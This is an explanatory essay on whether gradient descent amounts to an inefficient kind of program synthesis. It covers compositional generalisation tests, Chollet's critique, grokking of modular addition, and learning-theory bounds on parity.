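# Gradient descent as a data-inefficient way to find programs, and the evidence on compositional generalisation in neural networks

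## What do gradient descent, program synthesis and compositional generalisation mean?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers behind today's language and image models. Program synthesis is an older field of computer science. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh define it in *Program Synthesis* (2017) as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, given some specification of that intent. A trained network can itself count as a program, since it takes an input, carries out a series of operations and returns an output. Training is then a search for a program. François Chollet, the AI researcher who began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks in 2019, holds that this search needs far too much data and that a network with frozen weights cannot build new programs out of old ones. The opposing view is that gradient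 descent is a workable form of program synthesis.

### A program in four steps

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example that explains most of the terms. The input is the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

1. Sort the list: [1, 1, 3, 4, 5].
2. Add 1 to each number: [2, 2, 4, 5, 6].
3. Keep the numbers above 3: [4, 5, 6].
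4. Sum them: 15.

Each of these operations is a primitive, a basic operation built into the programming language, and the program is the whole sequence. A language like this one, which handles lists of integers and little else, is called a domain-specific language. This one comes from *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), and researchers still use it. For example, *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trains on programs of one to four steps and tests on programs of five.

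Now suppose someone has the pair [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] → 15 but no program. The pair is a specification. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case as a set of input-output pairs (I₁, O₁), …, (Iₙ, Oₙ), where the task is to find a program P in the language such that P(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every i. A specification can also be a logical constraint or an English sentence, but input-output pairs matter most here because a network can train on them too.

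Many programs can fit one input-output pair. "Multiply each number by 3 and take the largest" also turns [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] into 15. A second pair, [2, 7] → 8, rules that program out, since it would return 21. But no further pair can show whether the program should include the sorting step, because sorting a list does not change its sum. Choosing between the remaining programs requires a rule of preference, and Balog and colleagues note that a popular one is to take the shortest program that fits.

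The simplest way to search for programs that fit the examples is to list every program in the language, shortest first, and run each one on the examples. Balog and colleagues count 34 functions in their language (with "apply to each number" and "add 1" counted separately) and assume, as a simplification, that search time grows as 34 to the power of the number of steps, which is about 1.3 million for four steps and 45 million for five. Each task needs only one search, because the search produces code that can then run on any new list.

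The length of the search depends partly on the choice of primitives. In the original DeepCoder language, the filter has only four tests (positive, negative, even and odd), so it can't keep the numbers above 3 in a single step. A program can instead subtract 1 three times, keep the positive numbers, add 1 three times and then sum. That takes eight steps even without the sort, and 34 to the eighth power is about 1.8 trillion. A person who supplies a convenient primitive shortens the search enormously, and any comparison between program search and neural networks has to count that help.

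Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes alternatives to blind search, including genetic methods that mutate and recombine a pool of candidates, solvers that treat the whole problem as a set of constraints, and neural networks that guide the search. DeepCoder takes the last approach. Its network, trained by gradient descent on many generated tasks, uses the examples to estimate which functions the program probably contains, and the search tries those first.

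### The same pairs as training data

One could instead train a network on a large collection of such pairs, all produced by the four-step program. The network's weights, its adjustable numbers, start at random values. Given [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the network returns a number, and the training software measures how far that number is from 15. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the error. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in its direction and repeats the process over many examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples for each step.

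Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times the sum of the list. The sum is 14 and the right answer is 15, so with w = 1 the output is 14 and the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (14 − 15) × 14 = −28, so a larger w gives a smaller error. With a step size of 0.001, w becomes 1.028 and the output 14.392. Further steps bring w to 15/14 and the error on this pair to zero. On [2, 7], the same weight gives about 9.6, but the right answer is 8.

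So training has fitted the pair without finding the rule, as happened with "multiply by 3 and take the largest". More data and more weights make such accidents rarer but don't rule them out. The two methods search differently. The list language has nothing halfway between "sum" and "take the largest", and swapping one for the other changes the output abruptly. Gradient descent needs a space in which small changes have small effects, and a network's weights provide one.

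Much of the research uses a second training setup, in which a single network trains on many tasks rather than a separate network learning each program. For each task, the network receives a few input-output pairs and a new input, and must produce the matching output. Researchers hope it will then handle tasks that never occurred in training.

### Where the program is

People who say that a network "has" a program may mean that its weights encode one, that a prompt selects one, or that the network writes one as code. Each claim needs different evidence.

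The clearest case of a program in a network's weights comes from addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a LessWrong essay of January 2026, recounts the experiment. A small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, was trained on a fraction of the possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did no better than chance on the others. After much longer training, its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly perfect. Nanda and colleagues analysed the network in 2023 and found that its weights placed the numbers around a circle, so that it could add two numbers a and b by adding angles. To score a possible answer c, the network combines several terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), each with a different whole number k. These terms all reach their maximum when c is correct and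 tend to cancel when it is wrong.

That is an algorithm, and nobody programmed it into the network, but it is only a toy example. The essay presents it as support for the hypothesis that deep learning in general is a tractable kind of program synthesis, but acknowledges that the evidence does not show this happening everywhere. A network also has no labelled instructions or subroutines, so someone has to reverse-engineer the program before anyone can say what it is.

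In the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small text-processing programs, picked up as a by-product of learning to predict text, and the prompt as an address in that store. On this view, a request to explain list sorting in the voice of a pirate first retrieves knowledge about sorting and then a program for changing style. The same description covers in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. An example is a prompt containing three pairs from the four-step program followed by a new list. A correct answer is not enough to tell whether the model retrieved a stored procedure or assembled a new one, and researchers disagree about which happens.

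A model can also write a program out as code. The four-step example fits on one line of Python: `sum(x + 1 for x in xs if x + 1 > 3)`. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a learning method. A language model proposes candidate programs from a set of labelled examples, ordinary software runs each candidate on held-out examples, and the method returns the one with the fewest errors. The method relies on the model's earlier training to propose good candidates and doesn't update its weights.

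*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) reserves the term program synthesis for systems that return the program itself, and uses program induction for systems that only imitate the program's behaviour. In its example, Alice gives Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100. However many such questions he gets right, Alice cannot be certain that he has the rule rather than a close approximation to it. If he tells her that the function is x², she doesn't need to ask more. Much of the evidence about neural networks concerns program induction, so what it shows depends heavily on which questions the experimenter asked.

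### Known parts in new combinations

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. In the simplest design, the training data contain f(x) and g(x), and the learner is tested on f(g(x)). For example, let g shift a list three places to the left, moving the numbers that fall off to the end, and let f reverse the list. Shifting [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [4, 5, 1, 2, 3], and reversing that gives [3, 2, 1, 5, 4]. Reversing first and then shifting would give [2, 1, 5, 4, 3], so the learner must apply the functions in the right order as well as know what each one does.

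Such a test is out of distribution, meaning its cases differ in range or kind from the training data. Many other out-of-distribution tests are not compositional, such as testing a model on blurred photographs when it was trained on sharp ones.

The idea of compositional generalisation comes from the study of language, where the principle of compositionality is that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax joins them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, point out that this principle excludes nothing unless people agree on what the parts are, because one can treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Many experimenters therefore generate their data from an artificial language whose parts they have chosen, such as SCAN, a small set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. This also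 lets them control what is new to the model, which is much harder to be sure of when the model was trained on much of the web.

Macfarlane and colleagues use three tests that between them cover the main kinds.

| Kind of test | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| New pairings | more than 20 operations, each on its own | two or more operations, one after another |
| Longer combinations | shifts of 1 to 5 places | shifts of 6 to 10 places |
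| Parts extracted from wholes | shifts of 7, 8 and 9 places | shifts of 1, 2 and 3 places |

Linguists call success on new pairings systematicity and success on longer combinations productivity. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates systematicity with "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and productivity with "Mary knows that John loves Mary", a construction one can extend without limit. Extraction goes in the opposite direction, from combinations to their parts. For example, a shift of seven places is seven shifts of one, but the training data never include the single shift by itself.

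Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions for programs. In one of their tests of new pairings, each training program uses a single group of operations, and the test programs mix two groups. In another, the groups always appear in one order during training and in the reverse order at test. They also test whether a model can use an operation inside a larger program after seeing it only in isolation, and whether it can extend an operation by analogy. For the list language, the analogy test involves an operation that computes running results along a list. The training programs use it with subtraction and minimum, and the test programs need it with addition, multiplication and maximum. This requires more than recombination, because the training data never contain the extended operation. Hupkes and colleagues add other kinds of tests, such as whether a model's answer stays the same when a word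 is replaced by a synonym. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that networks do or do not generalise compositionally means very little unless the test is specified.

### Examples, computation and the moment of use

Sample efficiency concerns how few examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and computational efficiency concerns how much calculation it needs. Complaints that gradient descent is inefficient can refer to either. Singhal and colleagues show that a method can do well on one and badly on the other. An alphabet of ten symbols allows 10²⁰ programs that are 20 symbols long, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Yet if one of them is the true rule, the standard bound that Singhal and colleagues use implies that about 560 random examples are enough, meaning that with 95% probability, the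 first program to fit them all will be wrong on at most a tenth of new cases. Exhaustive search therefore needs little data but an impractical amount of computation. Gradient descent usually needs a manageable amount of computation, but for some short rules it needs vastly more examples than exhaustive search does.

The guarantee of 560 examples holds only for new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover longer lists or unfamiliar combinations. A learner could be sample-efficient in this sense and still fail every test in the table above. How much data gradient descent needs and how well neural networks generalise compositionally therefore require separate evidence.

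It also matters when search or learning happens. Static inference runs a network once with frozen weights, without any search or further learning on the task. Test-time adaptation is any search or learning that a system does on the test task. Test-time training is a form of this that updates the weights with a few steps of gradient descent on the task's examples. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers, is harder to classify because the weights stay fixed while the text the model works from keeps growing. Chollet counts methods of this type as test-time adaptation, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*.

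This distinction made a large difference in experiments by Macfarlane and colleagues. Their network turns the examples into a sequence of learned symbols, which works as a program, and then executes the symbols one by one. With a single pass and no search, it was perfect on tasks like those in training but scored 17% on new pairings and 0% on both longer shifts and extracted shifts. When the researchers kept the weights frozen and used gradient descent to adjust the symbol sequence to fit the examples, the scores rose to 91%, 99% and 100% respectively. An ordinary transformer with test-time training reached only 14% on new pairings and 0% on longer shifts.

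The improvement required a lot of computation. On the new-pairings test, the search took 100 gradient steps from each of 8,192 starting points. The networks were small, and the researchers designed the three tests themselves. On the harder DeepCoder tests, their system did about as well as an earlier method that had access to the true programs during training. Still, the search recombined the parts by using gradient descent on a program instead of on weights.

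## What is the claim against gradient descent, and what is the opposing view?

Chollet's argument starts from his description, in *Deep Learning with Python*, of a trained network as a large curve that gradient descent bends until it passes close to the training examples. Between examples the curve gives sensible values, so a network trained on thousands of cat photographs can recognise a new cat. Far from the examples, the training data doesn't constrain the curve. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who cope with situations unlike any they have met.

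One of his examples is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. He attributes this to a lack of sofas in the training data. But the standard ImageNet set has a category for studio couches, so the network's reliance on surface texture is a more likely cause.

Chollet illustrates how much data networks need with the example of a moon landing. A network that learned the launch settings by trial would need tens of thousands of launches, or even millions, whereas engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts, though they draw on centuries of earlier physics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), pressed him on a similar point, that children need years of drill before they can do algebra. Chollet agreed that nobody can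 build new programs without a stock of old ones, but he objects to how little a network can do with that stock once it has one.

He divides intelligence into extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them as new situations arise. He argues that gradient descent extracts abstractions fairly well, though it needs many orders of magnitude more data than people do. In his view, a network with frozen weights can retrieve these abstractions but can't recombine them.

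Chollet still sees a network as more than a lookup table. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, explain that a language model has too few weights to store every program separately, so training forces it to build new programs from pieces of old ones. When Patel asked whether this was generalisation, Chollet said it absolutely was. Both sides therefore accept that gradient descent reuses parts during training, but they disagree about whether a network can still do so after training has stopped.

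Chollet's evidence comes mostly from small changes to familiar questions. He writes that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the trick question with equal weights is all over the internet. He also told Patel that language models could handle a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, for common shifts such as three or five but not for nine. A shift of nine is no harder than a shift of three, so a model that had learned the general procedure could do both. It is fair to infer that the models he describes had not learned such general procedures, but this does not show that a model's frozen weights cannot hold them.

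Several of Chollet's statements about current models are out of date. So is Knoop's claim, from October 2024, that no AI system could solve ARC-AGI and that the solution would come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% two months later, and *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for that model on the original 2019 version, verified by the ARC Prize Foundation. Such models write out long reasoning before they answer, which Chollet counts as test-time adaptation, so the scores don't refute his claim about static inference. But given these scores, his broader statement that a language model is helpless with anything that has no direct equivalent in its training data no longer holds.

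He also says that language models are about 70% accurate at adding numbers, without naming a model or the number of digits, and that a transformer trained on sums doesn't learn the exact method. McLeish and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers trained on sums of up to 20 digits could reach 99% accuracy on sums of 100 digits. This is still not exact, and it depended on an input encoding that the researchers designed to mark each digit's place, but it is hard to explain as interpolation between familiar sums.

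### Similarity and structure

The argument is based on a theory of abstraction. Suppose someone finds many beetles, groups the ones that look alike and averages each group into a prototype. They then need to compare a new beetle with only a few prototypes. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction. It depends on a continuous measure of distance, and he thinks it underlies perception, intuition and all of modern machine learning.

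Chollet uses the term "program-centric abstraction" for finding exact matches of structure. Programmers do this when they notice that two pieces of code carry out the same steps and write one function to replace both. For example, "sort, add 1, keep the numbers above 3, sum" and "add 1, keep the numbers above 3, take the largest" share an exact two-step fragment, even though they return different numbers. Two instances can be enough to find such a fragment, whereas a reliable average takes many. Chollet holds that deep learning basically cannot produce such abstractions, and that people constantly mix both kinds of abstraction.

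He applies the same contrast to the two ways of finding a program. The table's rows on models, search and data are based on his chapter, and the row on computation is based on what he told Patel.

| | Machine learning | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | a smooth function with adjustable numbers | a graph of operations from a programming language |
| Search | gradient descent | discrete search |
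| Data | a lot | a couple of examples can be enough |
| Computation | relatively little, because the gradient points towards a solution | grows explosively with the length of the program |

Sorting is his example of a task that suits program synthesis. A neural network needs a massive amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. A few lines of Python sort a list of any length. Recognising handwritten digits, by contrast, suits a neural network. He guesses that thousands of lines of hand-written rules might reach 90% accuracy, and a trained network does better with much less work.

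Chollet admits that the boundary isn't sharp, since one can embed a discrete program in a continuous space, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. He objects that doing so is wasteful.

### Four separate claims

The argument combines four claims, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others.

1. A network of reasonable size cannot represent most programs, especially those that work in discrete steps.
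2. Even when suitable weights exist, gradient descent may not find them.
3. When gradient descent does find them, it needs far more examples than a search over discrete programs would.
4. With its weights frozen, a network can retrieve stored programs but cannot combine them into new ones.

Chollet's sorting example shows why the separation matters. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of networks that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. With it, the larger of two numbers a and b is exactly b + ReLU(a − b), and the smaller is exactly a − ReLU(a − b). For 3 and 1, this gives 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1. One such step puts two numbers in order, and a known fixed arrangement of nine steps sorts any five numbers. So a small network can sort five numbers perfectly if someone sets the weights by hand. If training fails to find such weights, or needs a million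 examples to do so, the problem is in the search or the data. Representation does limit length, because this network accepts exactly five numbers and sorting ten requires a bigger one.

A finished sorting routine in Python is as frozen as a trained network, and Chollet himself puts list-sorting programs, thermostats and trained networks in one class of automatons. He contrasts the network with the process that writes the routine. This leaves open whether training could give a network such a process, so that running the frozen weights on a few examples amounts to searching for a program. Patel suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might do this. Chollet replied, "Possibly. Why not?", but added that a model with this ability should be able to solve ARC puzzles, whose solutions are short programs.

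### Earlier rounds of the dispute

In 1988 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, argued that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A mind that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property automatically, since both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule for combining them. A neural network might be able to represent one thought without the other. They conceded that an engineer could wire a network to imitate a symbol system, but argued that the symbol system would then be what explained the systematicity.

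Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied with a way to store structure in a network's activity, called the tensor product. Suppose John is the vector (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of beloved is (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a person's vector by each number in a role's vector gives a two-by-two grid. For "John loves Mary", the grids for John as lover and Mary as beloved add up to a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). "Mary loves John" gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences have different grids even though they are built from the same vectors. Ordinary network operations can recover the parts from either grid. For example, multiplying it by (1, 0) returns the vector for whoever is the lover.

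Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that someone could build a network this way, but that nothing about networks requires it. In other words, Smolensky had shown what a network can represent, but had not shown whether a network would learn to represent it.

In 1998, the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When given 1111, it returned 1110. This happened because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the activity of the input unit that feeds it. The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so its weights kept their random starting values, while the last output unit learned to stay off. People who see a few such pairs usually conclude that the rule is to copy the number.

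This failure depends on giving each digit its own weights. A network that applies the same weights at every position, as transformers largely do, can apply what it learned from the other digits to the last one. Marcus's result is therefore a proof only about networks with separate weights for each digit. The more general worry remains that gradient descent gets no signal to change parts of a network that the training data never exercise.

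*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake and colleagues, 2017) illustrated the complaint about data with a network that learned Atari video games from about 924 hours of play per game, compared with roughly two hours for a human professional. Lake and colleagues proposed building in causal models and reusable parts. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) went further and defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and it proposed the first ARC puzzles as a test.

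Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, vindicates him because its leaked source code wraps the language model in a long hand-written control routine with 486 branch points. The routine is evidence that engineers find symbolic code useful for control, but not evidence about what the network can learn.

### Ndea and symbolic descent

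Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, now run a laboratory called Ndea to build an alternative. Its founding statement proposes guided program synthesis, a discrete search for programs that perfectly explain the observed data, with a neural network directing the search. The founders call program synthesis and deep learning equally important, and liken program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. They rate their chance of success as "low, but not zero".

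Knoop and Chollet explain the guidance with a map of the Paris metro. A discrete search that tries every sequence of stations to find a route soon becomes impractical. But if the stations are placed on a plane, straight-line distance gives a fast but fallible guess about which way to go, and the search can try the promising metro lines first. A network might learn a similar map of the space of programs. They also suggest a map of puzzle states, on which a line from the starting grid to the target grid would pass near the intermediate steps.

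Chollet describes a more radical project in a clip that Ndea posted in April 2026. He says the laboratory is trying to build an alternative to deep learning itself, based on what he calls symbolic descent. According to an interview summary on Summify, a site that condenses videos, the method would replace the fitted curve with the most concise symbolic model that explains the data, and would find that model by symbolic descent instead of gradient descent. Chollet expects such models to need much less data, run more efficiently and recombine better.

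All of this is still a research aim, and Ndea's statements contain no algorithm for symbolic descent and no test results. The project is also small, with a team of 15 listed in Y Combinator's *Ndea* profile. The hard part is that symbolic programs, like those in the list language, have no slope to descend. Clément Bonnet, a member of the laboratory, co-wrote the paper by Macfarlane and colleagues, whose system gets round this problem by making its programs continuous so that ordinary gradient descent can search them.

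### The case for gradient descent

The LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* takes the opposite view to Chollet's. It proposes that deep learning works because training already searches a very wide range of programs and favours the simple ones. The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data, and gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. No computer can carry out this method, and the essay's hypothesis is that deep learning is a practical approximation of it.

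If neural networks closely approximated Solomonoff induction, Chollet would be badly wrong about how much data they need. When the true rule is deterministic and takes n bits to write down, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to wrong predictions add up to at most about 0.69n, however many predictions it makes. For a 100-bit rule, that is at most about 69 mistakes in total. Networks often need far more examples than that to learn rules of similar length, so the approximation must be loose in at least some cases. The useful question is how loose it is, and in which cases.

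Readers in the comments first objected to the terminology. One, who had trained in program synthesis, pointed out that the term has decades of history and that brute-force enumeration, which the author wanted to contrast with deep learning, is a standard synthesis technique. The author dropped the term and restated the thesis as a denial that networks are black boxes that merely approximate functions. The commenter replied that this was hardly new. He expected networks to resemble biological systems or programs evolved by mutation, which are modular in many ways but fragile, with many odd connections between modules. He thought networks would find a fairly simple solution, but not the simplest. This position is much weaker than the comparison with Solomonoff induction suggests, and it fits the known failures better.

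The author claimed that, if the hypothesis is right, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling on progress, but that limits of data and efficiency could still stop progress in practice.

Mathematical work supports part of the case. Poggio and colleagues showed in 2017 that depth helps a network represent functions built from simpler functions. For example, a function of eight variables can be arranged like a knockout tournament, in which seven small functions each combine two inputs. For functions of modest smoothness, and leaving constants aside, the bound for approximating it within 0.1 is about 100 million units with one hidden layer, but about 700 for a deep network with the same tournament structure. Deep networks can therefore represent such compositions with relatively few units. The theorem assumes that the network's layout already matches the function, and it doesn't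 show that gradient descent will find the weights.

There is also evidence that networks favour simple functions before training begins. The smallest case is a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where x₁ and x₂ are bits. It can compute 14 different functions. Drawing w₁, w₂ and b at random from a standard normal distribution produces one of the two functions that ignore the input 55% of the time, and "1 only if both inputs are 1" 1.5% of the time.

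Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found the same pattern in a larger network in 2018. Their network took seven bits as input, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and they sampled its weights at random ten billion times. If every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice, but some appeared again and again, and their tables of outputs compressed well. Mingard and colleagues (2021) later found that SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the weights that fit the training data. The preference for simplicity therefore seems to come mostly from how networks turn weights into functions, with gradient descent adding little.

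This explains how a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise. But what counts as simple depends on the network. In Marcus's experiment, "copy the number" is the shorter rule for a programmer, but the network learned "copy the number and switch off the last digit". A preference for compressible output tables also differs from a preference for short programs, because some very short programs produce tables that look disordered.

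### How a network learned to add on a circle

The best-understood exact algorithm found by gradient descent is the one a network learned for addition modulo 113. The network's accuracy jumped late in training, a phenomenon Power and colleagues had named grokking in 2022. Nanda and colleagues found from the weights that the network computes a sum a + b in four steps.

1. The network converts each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. It does this for several circles at once. On the circle with k = 14, the number a sits 14a/113 of a turn from the start.
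2. It multiplies these sines and cosines together. School trigonometry gives cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and there is a similar rule for the sine, so the products yield the position of a + b without the network ever forming a + b as a number.
3. For each possible answer c, it compares the position of a + b with that of c, which gives the term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It adds up the results from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

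To compute 60 + 70 on the circle with k = 14, we add the positions of the two numbers. Ignoring complete turns, 60 sits at 49/113 of a turn and 70 at 76/113. These add up to 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The correct answer, 17, also sits at 12/113.

Using only this circle would be risky, because the wrong answer 25 sits right next to 17 on it and scores 0.998, against 1 for 17. Slight noise in the weights could swap them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, 25 scores about 1.4 and 18 scores about −2.

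The training history shows that gradient descent can move in small steps from memorised answers to an algorithm. The network had memorised its training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data, and the circular algorithm grew gradually in the weights over the next 8,000 or so. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. But Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that changes to the network's design can produce a different procedure for the same task.

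Patel cited grokking to Chollet as evidence for his own side. Chollet called it memorisation plus regularisation, an instance of the old principle that the shortest description of the data generalises best. He agreed that it leads to generalisation, but still held that a fitted curve can only generalise locally. Modular addition can't settle that point, because each input number has only 113 possible values and the network can't be tested outside that range.

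The example counts against Chollet's claims about representation and search, because a small network holds the exact procedure and gradient descent found it. But it supports his claim about data. The network trained on about 3,800 sums, 30% of the full table of 12,769. A program search that considers rules of the form "add, then take the remainder after dividing by n" needs only one example, 60 + 70 = 17, because n must divide 130 − 17 = 113, which is prime. However, that search is given addition and remainders, while the network had to learn both.

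## Why can gradient descent need far more examples than a search over programs?

In the addition example, the program search needed less data than the network partly because it started with the right primitives. Another explanation comes from learning theory. A program search tests whole rules against individual examples, while gradient descent usually works from averages over many examples, and for some rules those averages contain almost no information about which rule is correct.

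### Few examples, many candidates

Suppose the true rule is one of N candidates and the learner sees m random inputs with their correct answers. A candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs.

1. A bad candidate fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. There are fewer than N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most N × e^(−εm).
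3. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have m = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

With that many examples, a learner can pick any candidate that fits them and be fairly sure it is good. An alphabet of A symbols allows at most Aᴸ programs of length L, so ln N is at most L × ln A. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the length of the program, while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

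For a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 490 examples. The earlier figure of 560 includes about 70 more because the searcher doesn't know the program's length in advance. Doubling the length to 40 symbols raises the 560 examples to about 1,030, while the number of candidate programs grows from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be far more than a learner needs. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32 million) settings, so by the formula about 220 million examples would guarantee an error below a tenth. Real networks often need far fewer, probably because of their bias towards simple functions. Showing that gradient descent needs more data than program search therefore requires a lower limit on the number of examples gradient descent needs, and the best-known lower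 limits concern parity.

### Parity

Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a secret set of 10 positions is odd or even. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, a number whose natural logarithm is 30.5. For an error of at most 1/4 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives (30.5 + 4.6)/0.25, or about 140 examples.

Parity needs fewer examples. A wrong set gives the wrong label on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates it with probability 1/2. After 51 examples, there is a 99% chance that only the true set is left. No method can reliably identify the set from fewer than about 44 examples, because each label supplies at most one bit of information and choosing among 17 trillion sets takes 44 bits. A computer testing a billion sets a second could test them all in about five hours.

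These numbers assume that someone has restricted the search to parities of ten bits. Without that restriction, the search could cover all Python programs. A rule of this kind takes about 60 characters, for example `lambda x:sum(x[i]for i in[3,14,15,26,35,58,79,83,89,97])%2`. If programs can use any of the 128 ASCII characters, the bound that Singhal and colleagues use gives about 1,200 examples, which is still modest. But there are about 10¹²⁶ strings of that length, which is too many to search.

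### Why the average gradient is nearly silent

Every wrong set gives the wrong parity on exactly half the inputs, which helps an exhaustive search but defeats any method that improves a guess gradually. For example, with three-bit inputs, the secret set might be positions 1 and 2 and the guess positions 1 and 3. Position 1 counts in both, so the two parities agree exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is true of four of the eight inputs. The guess has one position right but does no better than chance. In the larger problem, a guess with nine of the ten positions right also scores 50%.

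Gradient descent has a related problem, although it doesn't have to guess sets. The label y is +1 for even parity and −1 for odd, and f is the network's output. The squared error on one input is (f − y)², so the slope of the average error with respect to a weight w is the average over inputs of 2(f − y) times the slope of f. The inputs are random bits whatever the secret is, so the secret affects this average only through y times the slope of f. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is therefore a correlation between the true parity and the slope of f, which is another function of the input.

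If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. With N possible secrets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N, and a typical correlation is at most about 1/√N. If the secret is 10 bits out of 100, √N is about 4 million, so changing the secret typically changes the average gradient by less than a millionth. An average over m random examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√m, so a learner would need trillions of examples to distinguish this change from the fluctuations.

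In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query learner, the standard model of a learner that works only from averages. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives the function's average to within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, any one function can have a correlation above the tolerance with at most a million parities. If the errors in the answers are as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, each query eliminates at most a million of the 17 trillion possible secrets, so the learner needs about 17 million queries.

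*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) considers the problem of learning a parity of k secret bits among n. The number of queries needed grows like nᵏ at a constant level of noise, while the number of examples that contain enough information to identify the secret bits grows only like k log n.

### What numerical precision does to the bound

Singhal and colleagues apply this to a version of SGD. Their procedure takes a fresh example, computes the gradient for a single weight and rounds it to b bits, which are all it learns from that example. They prove (Proposition 1) that if the procedure reaches an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 5/6, whichever of the N sets is the secret, then it must use at least on the order of √N/2ᵇ fresh examples.

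The proof converts the procedure into statistical queries. It measures the precision of each query by the number of examples needed to estimate the answer that accurately. To find the secret, the number of queries times the precision of each must be at least on the order of N. Both factors grow in proportion to the number of examples the procedure uses times 2ᵇ, so the number of examples times 2ᵇ must be at least on the order of √N, which is the square root in the bound.

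For 10 bits among 100, the bound depends heavily on the rounding. The table uses 1 for a constant that the proposition leaves unspecified.

| Bits per gradient value | Fresh examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 8 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 63 |
| 32 | 0.001 |

At 16 bits, the bound is below the 140 examples that are enough for a search. At 32 bits, a common precision for training networks, the bound is below one example, so it gives no information. Singhal and colleagues conclude that SGD needs about √N fresh examples, but this follows only if b is very small. They argue that many implementations effectively represent each gradient value with only a few bits. That would need checking for any particular training run.

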